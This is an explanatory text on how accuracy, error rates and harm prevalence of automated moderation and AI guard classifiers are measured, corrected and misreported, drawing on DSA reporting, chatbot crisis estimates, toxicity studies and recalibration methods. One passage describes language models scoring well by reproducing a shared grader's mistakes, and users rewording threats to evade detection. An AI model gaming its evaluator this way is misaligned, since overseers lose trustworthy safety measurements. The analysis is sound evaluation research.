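The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish indicators of the accuracy of their automated moderation and its possible rate of error. The largest platforms must break these indicators down by official EU language. The Act doesn't prescribe a formula, so a company could report any of several quite different figures as its accuracy or error rate. In the table of 10,000 items near the start, for example, 97 per cent of decisions were correct, 17 per cent of alarms were wrong and 10 per cent of harmful items raised no alarm.

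Results for each language are valuable because an average can hide poor performance in one of them. If 95 per cent of removals are in languages where precision is 92 per cent, and the rest are in a language where it is 60 per cent, overall precision is still about 90 per cent, but two in five removals in that language are mistakes. Even a figure for each language may be too broad when dialects differ, as Meta's trouble with Palestinian Arabic suggests.

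The legal duty covers only EU languages, not Arabic or Punjabi. After a case about a post in Punjabi, the Oversight Board asked Meta to publish error rates for each of its rules by country and language. In its report on late 2024, Meta said it was preparing an overview of its accuracy to share with the Board confidentially. It also pointed to its April 2024 EU report for the number of automatic removals under each policy, but those counts don't measure error rates.

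The share of automatic removals that a platform reverses on appeal is a convenient indicator of error, but it can differ greatly from the true error rate. Suppose software removes 10,000 posts, 1,500 of them wrongly. If 20 per cent of the people whose posts were wrongly removed appeal, along with 5 per cent of the others, and reviewers decide every appeal correctly, they will restore 300 posts from 725 appeals. The platform could report that it reversed 3 per cent of removals or 41 per cent of appeals, although 15 per cent of removals were wrong.

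The gap depends on who appeals, which may vary between languages for reasons unrelated to the classifier, such as whether people understand the notice or expect to lose. Warren's letter notes that Human Rights Watch documented more than 300 cases in which users could not appeal an account restriction because the buttons did not work, led nowhere or were disabled. When users cannot appeal, fewer decisions are reversed, which makes the software look more accurate.

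Appeals also need a reviewer who doesn't repeat the original mistake. In the Al-Shifa case, classifiers removed the video and then rejected the appeal. If the Board had not chosen the case, the removal would have counted as correct in a published reversal rate.

None of this shows how much harm the software missed. Someone whose threat stays up has no reason to appeal. Other users can report the threat if they see it and object, but a threat in a private group may reach only people who agree with it. In the example above, the number of reversals would be the same whether the software missed 500 harmful posts or 50,000. Finding those posts requires checking a sample of content that raised no alarm.

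### Rare conversations with chatbots

In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), OpenAI estimated that about 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania, and that 0.15 per cent showed explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI warned that because such conversations are rare, small differences in how it measures them can have a large effect on the numbers.

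To see how large, take a million users of whom 0.07 per cent, or 700, really are in this kind of crisis. A classifier with a recall of 80 per cent finds 560 of them. The false-positive rate then determines almost everything else:

| False-positive rate | False alarms | All users flagged | Apparent share | Correct alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 100 | 660 | 0.066% | 85% |
| 0.05% | 500 | 1,060 | 0.106% | 53% |
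| 0.1% | 999 | 1,559 | 0.156% | 36% |

With a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent, the classifier makes the problem look more than twice as large as it is, and nearly two in three of its alarms are false. The estimate in the top row is close to the truth partly because the missed users and the false alarms almost cancel out.

The arithmetic also limits what a published figure can mean. If 0.07 per cent were simply the share of users that a classifier flagged, its false-positive rate could not have been as high as 0.1 per cent, because the false alarms alone would have exceeded the total. A false-positive rate of 0.05 per cent would be possible and, with a recall of 80 per cent, would put the true share at about 0.025 per cent, roughly a third of the published figure. At the same recall, a false-positive rate of 0.01 per cent would put the true share at about 0.075 per cent.

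Ordinary tests can hardly distinguish a false-positive rate of 0.01 per cent from one of 0.05 per cent. If a company runs its classifier on 3,000 harmless conversations and gets no false alarms, the true rate could still be as high as 0.1 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Distinguishing the two lower rates takes tens of thousands of harmless examples, and they have to resemble real traffic. Novelists, medical students and people describing a relative's illness all discuss psychosis without being in crisis, and a curated test set may contain few such conversations.

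Rates also depend on whether messages or users are counted. OpenAI also estimated that 0.01 per cent of messages contained possible signs of psychosis or mania. False alarms accumulate across a user's messages, as they did with the guard that checked replies after every sentence. If each message had an independent false-positive rate of 0.001 per cent, about 0.1 per cent of people who sent 100 messages in a week would be flagged at least once. Heavier use of the chatbot could therefore raise the apparent share of users in crisis even if the true share stayed constant.

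Changes over time and comparisons between companies call for similar caution. With a recall of 80 per cent, an increase in the false-positive rate from 0.05 to 0.08 per cent would raise the apparent share in the example by more than a quarter, even if nothing changed among the users. A new version of the classifier could easily cause such an increase. Two developers' figures are comparable only if both count the same signs over the same period, use the same unit (users or messages), and correct for their own false alarms and misses.

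### Scanning for child sexual abuse material

Images of child sexual abuse are extremely rare in private messages, and scanning for them involves the largest volumes of content. Some scanning software compares each file with a database of images that people have already identified, so it has no classifier threshold in the sense used so far. Meta uses similar databases, which it calls Media Matching Service banks, for other banned videos. Matching works well for copies, but platforms need a classifier to detect new images, or messages in which an adult tries to groom a child.

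Meta says that Facebook, Instagram and Threads sent more than 1.7 million reports to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in the first quarter of 2025 and over 2.6 million in the fourth. Reports about photos and videos rose from over 1.4 million to over 2 million, and reports about inappropriate interactions with children rose from over 281,000 to over 660,000. The increase could reflect more abuse, better detection, a lower threshold or repeated sharing of the same files. The totals don't measure how many reports were mistaken or how much abuse Meta failed to find.

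The EU adopted a temporary law in 2021 that let messaging services do such scanning voluntarily. In return, they had to report the volume of data they processed, the cases they found and their error rates. In its December 2023 report on the law, the European Commission found that providers had supplied incomplete data in different forms. It could not conclude definitively whether the scanning was proportionate, that is, whether the benefit justified the intrusion on everyone whose messages were scanned.

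An error rate without a clear denominator would not have settled the question anyway. Suppose a service scans a billion images, of which 1,000 show abuse. Its classifier finds 900 of those and wrongly flags 0.001 per cent of the harmless images, or about 10,000. The provider could report an error rate of 0.001 per cent, the share of harmless images it flagged, or 92 per cent, the share of its alarms that were wrong. A regulator needs the first figure to judge the risk to an ordinary user's photograph, and the second to judge how many of the flagged images that reviewers or police open will be innocent.

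Human review before a report can remove many of these false alarms, but it can't recover the 100 images that the classifier missed. If a provider counts only the mistakes that remain after review, the data have another gap, because the published error rate describes the classifier and the reviewers together. Another service that uses the same classifier and threshold with fewer reviewers can't expect to match that rate.

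## Studies of the link between the label and actual harm

A classifier can agree with human labels as often on a new platform as on the old one and still be much worse at finding content that hurts people. For example, it might give the comment "You are an idiot" a score of 0.85. That score predicts how raters will judge the comment against a definition such as "rude, disrespectful or unreasonable", and the label records their actual judgment. The operator may instead care about effects on the person insulted, such as whether they stop posting, become depressed or are attacked in the street.

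In social science, construct validity is how well a measure captures what it is meant to measure. Hartmann and colleagues explain why tests against labelled data can't establish it for the toxicity classifier Perspective. The toxicity labels in benchmarks usually came from the same annotation scheme as Perspective's training data, so a good result shows only that Perspective reproduces that scheme. Tehabsim and colleagues checked two common AI safety test sets, HarmBench and StrongREJECT, by hand and found that the labels "did not reliably track actionable harm".

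### Equal precision, unequal harm

Suppose a classifier has a precision of 80 per cent on two platforms. On the first, 20 per cent of the items that raters label harmful lead to a real injury or loss, as do 0.1 per cent of the rest. On the second, the rates are 5 per cent and 1 per cent, perhaps because users there shrug off crude insults and the serious threats are politely worded. With $P$ for precision, $h_1$ for the harm rate among items labelled harmful and $h_0$ for the rate among the rest, the share of alarms that concern real harm is

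$$P\,h_1 + (1-P)\,h_0$$

This comes to 16 per cent on the first platform and 4 per cent on the second.

The share of harm missed also depends on recall and the base rate. Suppose each platform has 100,000 items, raters would label 1 per cent of them harmful, and recall is 80 per cent.

| | First platform | Second platform |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Precision | 80% | 80% |
| Items labelled harmful that raise no alarm | 20% | 20% |
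| Items that lead to real harm | 299 | 1,040 |
| Of these, items that raise an alarm | 160 | 42 |
| Share of real harm missed | 46% | 96% |

By the usual measures, the classifier works equally well on both platforms, but on the second it misses nearly all the damaging items. Even a classifier that matched all the raters' labels would miss 990 of the 1,040 damaging items there (95 per cent), because raters consider those 990 harmless.

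The table assumes that, among items with the same label, those that raise an alarm are no more damaging than those that don't. A classifier that gives the worst threats the highest scores would do better than the table shows. The problem also differs from concept shift, because raters could judge every item as before even if its consequences changed.

### How much raters disagree

To measure those harm rates, researchers would have to follow up individual posts and their readers. Raters' opinions are much easier to collect, but they depend heavily on who the raters are. For *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, Kumar, Kelley and colleagues had five people rate each of 107,620 comments on a five-point scale from "not at all toxic" to "extremely toxic". All five gave the same rating to only 15 per cent of the comments.

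Raters would probably disagree less on ordinary traffic, because Kumar and colleagues deliberately included more comments from the score ranges that had divided raters in a pilot study. People who had been targets of toxic content had 1.48 times the odds of rating a comment toxic, after controls for other characteristics. People who had seen others targeted had 0.78 times the odds, possibly because they had become used to such content. If so, raters from a community where abuse is routine could label less of it toxic even though it hurts the targets just as much. The evidence for this is weak, though, because participants answered the questions about their experiences after rating the comments, which may have influenced their answers.

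People who rate a comment as toxic also don't necessarily want it removed. Participants personally did not want to see 37 per cent of the comments rated at least slightly toxic. They thought 70 per cent of the comments they wanted to avoid should be banned from the internet altogether. Thirty per cent of participants would not have removed any comments. An operator who uses toxicity labels to decide what to delete is therefore relying on ratings that don't measure whether people want a comment removed.

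### From five ratings to one label

To turn graded ratings into a yes-or-no label, researchers have to choose how to combine the ratings and where to set the cutoff. Kumar and colleagues counted a comment as toxic if the median of its five ratings was "moderately toxic" or higher. They had considered using the highest rating, but found that a single outlier often determined the result. One comment in their data received two ratings of "very toxic", one of "moderately", one of "slightly" and one of "not at all", so it counted as toxic. If the cutoff had been one step higher, the comment would not have counted as toxic by the median but still would have by the highest rating.

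The rule for combining ratings can greatly change the base rate. Suppose five raters independently rate each comment, and each has a 30 per cent chance of rating it at least moderately toxic. The median rule would label 16 per cent of the comments toxic, while the highest-rating rule would label 83 per cent toxic. Two teams could therefore report very different precision for the same classifier, threshold and comments. When participants' ratings were combined under the median rule, only 51 per cent of comments with Perspective scores above 0.9 were labelled toxic. The highest-rating rule would have labelled at least as many toxic, and probably many more.

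If people disagree, an operator could give each user a separate threshold. Kumar and colleagues tested this using the comments each participant did not want to see. The single threshold with the best F1 for all participants together had an accuracy of 0.37. Choosing the best threshold for each participant raised average accuracy to 0.68, the 86 per cent improvement mentioned earlier.

The improvement is less impressive than it sounds because the starting accuracy, 0.37, was very low. That accuracy, the reported precision of 0.35 and the best F1 are consistent only if the shared threshold flagged nearly every comment and participants wanted to avoid about a third of them. In that case, flagging nothing would have been right about 66 per cent of the time, almost as often as the personal thresholds were. Each personal threshold was also based on just 20 comments, and Kumar and colleagues describe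 no test on new ones. For 21.6 per cent of participants, the best threshold was zero, which flags every comment.

Thresholds for whole demographic groups are less likely to fit chance patterns, because each uses many more ratings, but they helped much less. Separate thresholds by age raised accuracy by 20.6 per cent, those by political affiliation made no difference, and those by race lowered accuracy by 2.7 per cent. Moving the threshold can accommodate people who want more or less filtering in general, but it can't resolve disagreements about how to rank the comments.

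### Does toxic content drive people away?

Jigsaw's definition of toxicity includes the testable prediction that a toxic comment is likely to make people leave a discussion. For *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025) recruited 742 people, mostly through Twitter advertisements, to install a browser extension. The extension only recorded what people saw for the first two weeks, then hid toxic text on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube from a randomly chosen group for six weeks without telling them.

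The extension used Detoxify, an open-source classifier trained to a nearly identical definition, with a threshold of 0.3. Detoxify's AUROC on its original test was 0.986, so it almost always scored a comment labelled toxic above one that wasn't. The extension hid 7 per cent of the content and lowered the average toxicity score of what people saw by 73 per cent.

When the extension hid toxic content, time on Facebook fell by 9.2 per cent, or 1.3 minutes a day, and a combined index of activity on the three platforms fell by 0.054 standard deviations. Both should have risen if toxic content drives people away. People spent 1.8 minutes more a day on other sites where the extension hid nothing. Their own posts and comments became 30 per cent less toxic on Facebook and 25 per cent less toxic on Twitter.

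Lower use doesn't necessarily mean that people were worse off. In a separate survey experiment with 4,120 people, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues found that participants who saw more toxic posts were 6.1 percentage points more likely to open the comments. When participants were asked how much they would need to be paid to read similar posts again, there was some evidence that they wanted more for hateful posts than for neutral ones, but swearing made no clear difference. Someone may dislike a hateful post and still feel drawn to read the replies, so a platform that measures satisfaction by time spent would overestimate how satisfied that person is.

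The experiment counts against the prediction in Jigsaw's definition but doesn't fully refute it. People can leave one argument and stay on the platform, and a few may leave because of abuse while many others stay to watch. Toxicity may also discourage people from joining. In *The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate*, Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz (2024) studied the NetzDG, a German law that threatened large platforms with fines of up to 50 million euros for failing to remove hateful posts promptly. They estimate that the law raised the number of unique users of the affected platforms by 8.1 per cent, compared with other platforms and other countries. Less toxicity could therefore attract more people even if each existing user spends less time on the site.

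In *Persistent interaction patterns across social media platforms and over time*, Avalle, Di Marco and colleagues (2024) scored about 500 million comments from eight platforms with Perspective and counted those above 0.6 as toxic. As long conversations continued, fewer different people took part, but the toxic share stayed about the same. Participation fell similarly in toxic and non-toxic conversations, and they conclude that toxicity is not associated with participation. *Disentangling participation in online political discussions with a collective field experiment* even found that active users commented more in more toxic communities. But Avalle and colleagues selected long conversations for their test, which excludes any that toxicity ended early, and no one can tell from comments who read an insult and decided not to reply.

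The label predicts harm better when the comment is aimed at a particular person. Smirnov, Oprea and Strohmaier (2023), in *Toxic comments are associated with reduced activity of volunteer editors on Wikipedia*, analysed 57 million comments on the pages where Wikipedia editors write to one another. They counted each editor's active days in the 100 days before and after receiving a toxic comment, then subtracted the change for similarly active editors who had received a non-toxic comment. Editors lost between 0.3 active days on the Italian Wikipedia and 1.9 on the French, with 1.2 on the English. Those who received toxic comments were also more likely to leave for good, at every level of experience and in all six languages.

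Smirnov and colleagues could not assign insults at random, so some of the loss may come from the quarrel that led to the comment. The loss was larger at higher toxicity thresholds, which is consistent with a real effect but also with nastier comments coming from worse quarrels. Smirnov and colleagues warn against comparing the size of the effect across languages, because the same threshold may not represent the same level of toxicity in each.

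Readers of a feed and the targets of insults can respond to the same kind of content in opposite ways. If an operator moves a threshold from a news feed to private messages, the labels may be equally accurate in both places, but the harm caused by content the classifier misses may differ greatly.

### When hiding toxic posts made people feel worse

*Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues, 2026), a randomised trial of the link between scores and distress, found the opposite of what most people would expect. For six weeks, a similar browser extension hid posts and comments on Facebook, X and Reddit from the treated group if their Perspective score exceeded 0.33. For half of that group, it also hid content that scored high on an experimental measure of language that treats others as inferior or as outsiders. The extension hid nothing from half of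 the control group and hid random content at a similar rate from the other half.

The treatment cut the toxic share of what people saw from 7.75 to 0.05 per cent, but their symptoms of anxiety and depression rose by 0.15 standard deviations relative to the control group (95 per cent interval about 0.05 to 0.25). The rise was 0.7 points on a 21-point anxiety scale and 1.0 point on a 27-point depression scale. The share of people with at least moderate symptoms on either scale rose by 12.1 percentage points. Hiding random posts had no effect, so disruption of the feed is an unlikely explanation.

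Loneliness also rose, by 0.34 standard deviations. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues think the hidden posts had kept people in touch with what their friends and political allies were arguing about. Symptoms rose more among people whose feeds contained more posts from ordinary users than from public figures and organisations. The effect was 0.17 standard deviations for people who mainly used Facebook and 0.21 for those who mainly used X, but only 0.01 for those who mainly used Reddit, where discussion is organised by topic. A threshold of 0.33 on the same classifier therefore seems to have had different consequences on different platforms, though the researchers did not randomly assign people to platforms.

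The evidence is one working paper, partly funded by Jigsaw, and its main analysis includes 664 of the 1,394 people who enrolled. Dropout was similar in the treatment and control groups, which makes bias less likely, but the participants mostly used social media on a computer. The extension hid posts only from the person using it, while everyone else could still read and discuss them. A platform that removed the same posts for everybody would not isolate one user in this way, so its effect on loneliness could be quite different.

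In the example of the two platforms, removing a flagged item either prevents harm or does nothing. The trial suggests that removal can also hurt the reader, at least on average and when it happens privately. The posts may still harm the people they target. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues say that the harms of toxic content are well established, and suggest labelling such posts, or moderating posts from friends more lightly, instead of hiding everything above a threshold.

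### Hateful posts and violence offline

Violence is too rare to study in an experiment with a few hundred people, so researchers have looked for events that change what large populations see. In *Fanning the Flames of Hate*, Müller and Schwarz (2019) found that anti-refugee sentiment on Facebook predicted more crimes against refugees in German municipalities with higher social media use than in otherwise similar ones. The relationship disappeared during major Facebook and internet outages, and posts about other subjects did not predict the crimes. A general rise in hostility would not easily explain the effect of the outages.

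Germany's NetzDG law allows a test of whether actual harm falls when toxicity scores fall. Jiménez Durán and colleagues used Perspective to score tweets that contained the word "refugee". After the law took effect, the toxicity of tweets by the most toxic quarter of users fell by 19 per cent of its earlier average, relative to other users. Across municipalities, anti-refugee incidents fell by 1 per cent after the law for each additional standard deviation in the share of residents who followed the far-right party AfD on Facebook. A separate comparison of Germany with a weighted combination of other countries suggests that the law led to about 250 fewer hate crimes of all kinds a year.

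These results support a link between online hate and violence, but they don't show how often posts scoring above a particular threshold lead to harm. Jiménez Durán and colleagues measured toxicity on Twitter but exposure mainly through Facebook, and they never matched a scored post to a crime. They could also collect only tweets that had survived moderation, so part of the fall in toxicity reflects deleted posts.

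The violence also does not seem to depend on the quality that raters judge. The reduction was twice as large for attacks by several people as for attacks by one person, and survey respondents' attitudes to refugees did not improve. Jiménez Durán and colleagues infer that the law made attacks harder to organise. If they are right, a calm post that gives a time and an address could be more dangerous than a page of insults, yet raters asked about rudeness might not flag it. An operator worried about violence would need labels for coordination, and lowering a toxicity threshold would be a poor substitute.

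### Labels that enforce a policy

Moderators can reply that their labels were never meant to predict injury. If a forum bans personal attacks, a moderator only has to decide whether a comment is a personal attack, and the rule applies even if the comment doesn't upset the target. Users can learn such a rule in advance and appeal when someone misapplies it, which they couldn't do if the forum removed whatever it predicted would upset somebody. In *Online Hate Speech, Offline Harm, and the Case for Content Moderation* (2025), Müller and Schwarz recommend clear, narrow rules based on existing law, partly to answer accusations of censorship. The NetzDG required platforms to act on speech that was already illegal.

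This is a good defence of precision and recall as measures of enforcement. A platform that wants to know whether its software applies the rules correctly should compare its decisions with those of people who do. Meta's published precision figures are based on this comparison, so the weak association between toxicity and distress doesn't count against them.

The defence doesn't cover an operator who justifies a threshold by the harm it prevents. Elkan's cost rule uses the cost of a miss, which depends on how often labelled items lead to real harm. In the two-platform example, suppose each real harm is 20 times as bad as a wrongful removal, and removing an item prevents the harm. Leaving up an item that raters would label harmful then costs an average of 4 units on the first platform (20 per cent of 20) and 1 unit on the second. If we also count the small cost of harm from the other items,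 the best threshold on a calibrated score is about 0.20 on the first platform and 0.44 on the second. An operator moving between the platforms would therefore need a new threshold even if the score distributions, raters and policy stayed the same.

The same limit applies to researchers who report a fall in toxic posts as a fall in harm. Their count may be an accurate record of rule-breaking, but to show that harm fell, they need evidence about what happened to people. The studies of readers, Wikipedia editors and refugees each found a different relationship between toxic posts and harm.

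### When the flagged share becomes a target

A flagged share is most useful when nobody has a reason to manipulate it. If a manager had to cut the flagged share on the second platform in the earlier example from 1 per cent to zero, removing every flagged post would achieve this and prevent 4 per cent of the harm. Raising the threshold to 1 would also bring the share to zero, but without removing any posts. Users who learn which words raise an alarm can also lower the share by rewording their threats.

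Filtering makes the problem worse when the same classifier both removes items and measures the result. Suppose a developer has 10,000 chatbot replies, 1,000 of them harmful, and a guard model with a recall of 80 per cent and a false-positive rate of 5 per cent. The model flags 800 harmful replies and 450 harmless ones, and the developer deletes them all.

| | Before filtering | After filtering |
|---|---|---|
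| Replies | 10,000 | 8,750 |
| Harmful replies | 1,000 | 200 |
| Harmful share | 10% | 2.3% |
| Share flagged by the same guard | 12.5% | 0% |
| Recall of the guard | 80% | 0% |

Filtering removes most of the harmful replies, but the guard flags none of those that remain. Its recall at the old threshold has fallen to zero because it had already missed all of them. A chatbot trained on the filtered replies could learn from the 200 harmful examples still present, and its training data would exclude the 450 harmless ones that the guard had wrongly flagged. If those include neutral sentences about minorities, the chatbot may learn to avoid the subject, and the same guard would classify that avoidance as safe.

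Hartmann and colleagues argue that this happened on a large scale with Perspective. Developers used it to label data, to filter language models' training text and to grade the finished models. Hartmann and colleagues say this ended up "rewarding errors rather than catching them". A language model could therefore score well by reproducing Perspective's mistakes. A second classifier could expose some of these errors, but only if it wasn't trained on the same labels.

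The German study is less vulnerable to this problem because the law did not judge platforms by their Perspective scores. If the fines had depended on those scores, platforms could have achieved the same 19 per cent fall by warning users which words to avoid. Jiménez Durán and colleagues could also check the result against records of attacks on refugees, which no platform controlled.

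## Trials of recalibration and corrected counts

When a threshold stops working in a new setting, an operator can move it to make the alarms useful again. A researcher who only wants to know how much harm there is can keep the threshold and correct the count, which can then be accurate even if nobody knows which posts are harmful. A threshold that suits moderators can still give a poor count. Some of these repairs need only unlabelled posts from the new setting, while others need people to label a sample.

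### Resetting the threshold on harmless traffic

Quantile resetting resets the threshold with the same percentile method of capping false positives, but uses harmless items from the new setting. This corrects for any change in how harmless items score, whatever the cause.

A cap on the false-alarm rate is more precise when the threshold is set on a larger sample. In one set of tests, Zhang and colleagues set thresholds for a 5 per cent rate on 264 to 343 harmless examples, then measured rates between 2.2 and 6.7 per cent on separate images from the same benchmark. Chance would produce roughly this spread, since a sample of 300 leaves the true rate uncertain by about 2.5 percentage points either way. Reducing that uncertainty to half a point either way takes about 7,300 harmless examples.

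Unlabelled traffic can stand in for harmless traffic if the share of posts that are harmful is far below the cap on the alarm rate. If the cap is 1 per cent and 0.1 per cent of posts are harmful, those posts can account for at most a tenth of the permitted alarms. If 1 per cent of posts are harmful, they could account for every permitted alarm.

Resetting the threshold can't restore recall if the classifier no longer reliably ranks harmful cases above harmless ones, as happened when Zhang and colleagues moved probes between benchmarks. On a single benchmark, they also tried raising an alarm only when a second, slower check agreed with the probe. False alarms fell to between 0 and 1.1 per cent, but recall also fell, in one case from 34.9 to 4.2 per cent.

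### A guarantee for false alarms

Conformal calibration is a form of quantile resetting that comes with a mathematical guarantee. Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026), in *ConformalGuard*, tested it on classifiers that separate phishing and spam from legitimate email. They scored $n$ legitimate emails, then gave each new email $x$ the value

$$p(x) = \frac{1 + \#\{i : s_i \ge s(x)\}}{n+1}$$

where the count is the number of legitimate emails that scored at least as high. An alarm goes off if $p(x)$ is at or below the cap. With 2,000 legitimate emails and a cap of 1 per cent, this means that no more than 19 of them scored as high as the new one. If a new legitimate email is no different in kind from the 2,000, its score is equally likely to take any of the 2,001 places in the ranking. Its chance of being in the top 20 is 20/2,001, just under 1 per cent. Ties count against an alarm, which makes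 the method cautious.

Bista and colleagues compared this with an ordinary threshold chosen on a separate validation set, also for a 1 per cent false-positive rate:

| Classifier | Different scores it gave | Ordinary threshold: recall, false-positive rate | Conformal threshold: recall, false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, trained on the task | 1,176 | 99.6%, 0.8% | 99.5%, 0.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 11 | 93.8%, 4.0% | 87.5%, 0.8% |
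| GPT-4o | 10 | 88.7%, 1.5% | 56.4%, 0.1% |

Temperature scaling and isotonic regression did not change the alarms from Claude and GPT-4o. The models gave only 10 or 11 different scores, so the threshold stayed between the same two neighbouring values.

Claude's false-alarm rate of 4.0 per cent probably wasn't due to chance. If the true rate had been 4 per cent, about 68 of the 1,705 legitimate validation emails should have raised an alarm, and chance would almost never have reduced that to the permitted 17. Either the two sets of emails differed, or the threshold landed on one of Claude's 11 scores and every email with that score raised an alarm. If tied scores were the cause, moving the ordinary threshold up one step would have worked just as well. Bista and colleagues agree that an ideally chosen ordinary threshold could match the conformal one, because both use the same ranking.

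GPT-4o had no usable threshold with a false-positive rate between 0.1 and 1.5 per cent, so the cap on false positives reduced its recall by a third. Averaging three randomised runs produced 105 different scores and raised recall to 73.2 per cent, with a false-positive rate of 0.5 per cent.

The guarantee holds on average over possible calibration samples, so the false-positive rate can still exceed the cap with an unlucky sample. When Bista and colleagues calibrated BERT on 100 legitimate emails, the false-positive rate averaged 0.6 per cent with a standard deviation of 0.6 points. With 1,000 emails, the standard deviation fell to 0.2 points. They recommend using at least 1,000.

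It also requires exchangeable data, meaning that shuffling the calibration emails together with future legitimate emails would not change the probabilities. Moving to a new setting usually breaks this condition. BERT's rate rose to 2.1 per cent when the calibration emails came from the company Enron and the test emails from SpamAssassin, a public collection for testing spam filters. Operators therefore need calibration items from the new setting, and fresh ones after each software update.

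Even with the right data, the guarantee covers only false alarms. It would still hold if phishers reworded their emails so that none raised an alarm.

### Refitting the scores on local labels

To weigh false alarms against missed harm, an operator needs scores that are true probabilities in the new setting, and producing them requires examples of both classes. Vidgen and colleagues tested recalibration on abuse of candidates in the 2017 British general election. They sampled 50 tweets from each twentieth of Perspective's score range, 1,000 in all from a set of 8.93 million, and had five trained annotators label each one. They drew another 1,000 in the same way for a hate speech classifier published by Davidson and colleagues in 2017. They then fitted a smooth curve relating each classifier's scores to the majority labels.

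A Perspective score of 0.7 corresponded to a probability of only about 0.2 that a tweet was toxic. For the Davidson classifier, the probability did not exceed 0.4 at any score, so an operator who wanted to act only on tweets that were more likely hateful than not would never raise an alarm. The refit cannot fix that, because it does not change how the classifier ranks tweets. The AUROC was 0.899 for Perspective and 0.745 for the Davidson classifier.

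Vidgen and colleagues fitted the new Perspective curve on 80 per cent of the tweets and tested it on the rest. The Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the label (1 or 0), fell from 0.25 to 0.06. Much of this improvement was easy to get, because if 10 per cent of the test tweets were toxic, giving every tweet a probability of 10 per cent would have scored 0.09.

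By 1,000 tweets, each new label was adding considerably less precision. The calibration curve was least certain for scores between about 0.5 and 0.8, where operators often put their thresholds, so Vidgen and colleagues suggest collecting more labels there. But more labels would not settle the disagreement between annotators. Among the same 1,000 tweets, one annotator found 12 toxic and another found 103. A refit also describes only the tweets it came from, so using it at the next election assumes that the curve has stayed the same.

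### Separate thresholds for groups, and leaving hard cases to people

One curve for a whole platform can hide large errors for particular groups. Surana (2026), in *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention*, trained a small language model on news comments and tested it on 20,000 more. The model had an AUROC of 0.940 and an error rate of 5.35 per cent, but the error rate was 19.9 percentage points higher on comments that mentioned white people than on comments that mentioned no identity group. For example, the model gave a toxicity score of 0.68 to a harmless comment comparing how often police shoot white and black people.

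Surana then used validation data to choose a separate threshold for each group, to bring that group's error rate as close as possible to the rate for comments without an identity group.

| Group mentioned | Extra errors, one threshold | Extra errors, group threshold |
|---|---|---|
| White | 19.9 points | 19.7 points |
| Muslim | 9.3 points | 11.2 points |
| Male | 5.1 points | 4.7 points |
| Christian | 3.8 points | 3.0 points |
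| Female | 3.6 points | 4.7 points |

Surana attributes the failure to a small number of harmless comments with extreme scores, but in this model only 0.5 per cent of the harmless comments about white people scored above 0.9. Weak ranking within the group is a simpler explanation, because the AUROC among comments that mentioned white people was only 0.763. A group threshold can correct only a uniform shift in scores, and choosing the threshold requires enough labelled comments about the group. Surana's test set had only 83 comments that mentioned Jewish people.

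With abstention, the software classifies a comment only when its score is close to 0 or 1 and sends the uncertain cases to a moderator. When Surana's model classified only the 70 per cent of comments it was most confident about, its error rate fell from 5.35 to 0.75 per cent. Moderators would have to read the other 30 per cent, which is 300,000 comments a day on a site that receives a million.

The benefit was uneven across groups. For comments that mentioned white people, Surana's curves show an error rate of at least 14 per cent however many comments the model passed to moderators (the gaps reported elsewhere in the paper imply about 12 per cent at the 70 per cent level). The model was confident in many of these mistakes, so it never passed them on. In a model Surana trained to do well on its worst group, passing on more comments even raised the error rate among the rest. An operator therefore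 has to measure errors among the confident decisions, separately for each group, before relying on abstention.

### Correcting a count for known errors

A count needs a different repair because false alarms inflate it and misses reduce it. With $\pi$ for the base rate, $R$ for recall and $F$ for the false-positive rate, the share of items that raise an alarm is

$$A = \pi R + (1-\pi)F$$

Solving for the base rate gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

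$$\hat{\pi} = \frac{A - F}{R - F}$$

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives the formula in this form and adds the condition that recall must exceed the false-positive rate. The correction requires no labels from the new setting if both rates carry over from the old one, as they do under label shift.

In a hypothetical example, 0.5 per cent of a platform's posts are harmful. A researcher uses a recall of 0.9 and a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent, both from an earlier setting.

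| What changed in the new setting | Posts that raise an alarm | Corrected count using the old rates |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.55% | 0.50% |
| Recall fell to 0.6 | 0.40% | 0.33% |
| False-positive rate rose to 0.3% | 0.75% | 0.72% |
| Both | 0.60% | 0.55% |

In the second row, the corrected count is further from the truth than the raw alarm rate because the correction removes the false alarms correctly but allows for too few misses. As long as recall stays at 0.6, every estimate will be two-thirds of the true figure, so a trend within the new setting would still have the right shape, but a comparison with the old setting would be wrong. In the last row, two failures nearly cancel out, so a plausible count is weak evidence that the old rates still hold.

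The error rates are themselves estimates. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the variance of the corrected count, which in the notation used here is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat{\pi}) \approx \frac{\dfrac{A(1-A)}{n} + (1-\pi)^2\,\dfrac{F(1-F)}{m_0} + \pi^2\,\dfrac{R(1-R)}{m_1}}{(R-F)^2}$$

for $n$ unlabelled items, $m_0$ labelled harmless ones and $m_1$ labelled harmful ones. In the example, with a million posts, 3,000 harmless labels and 100 harmful ones, the estimate of 0.5 per cent is uncertain by about 0.13 points either way. More than nine-tenths of the variance comes from the false-positive rate. Lee and colleagues' rule for dividing up the labels recommends about 18 harmless items for every harmful one here. The denominator also matters, because a small gap between recall and the false-positive rate magnifies every other error.

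### Estimating the base rate without new labels

The Rogan–Gladen correction uses only the number of alarms, but the scores contain more information. Suppose harmless items averaged a score of 0.10 in the old setting and harmful items averaged 0.80. If the average across all items in the new setting is 0.17, and each class has kept its old average, the base rate is (0.17 − 0.10)/(0.80 − 0.10), or 10 per cent. This is the Rogan–Gladen formula with average scores in place of alarm rates.

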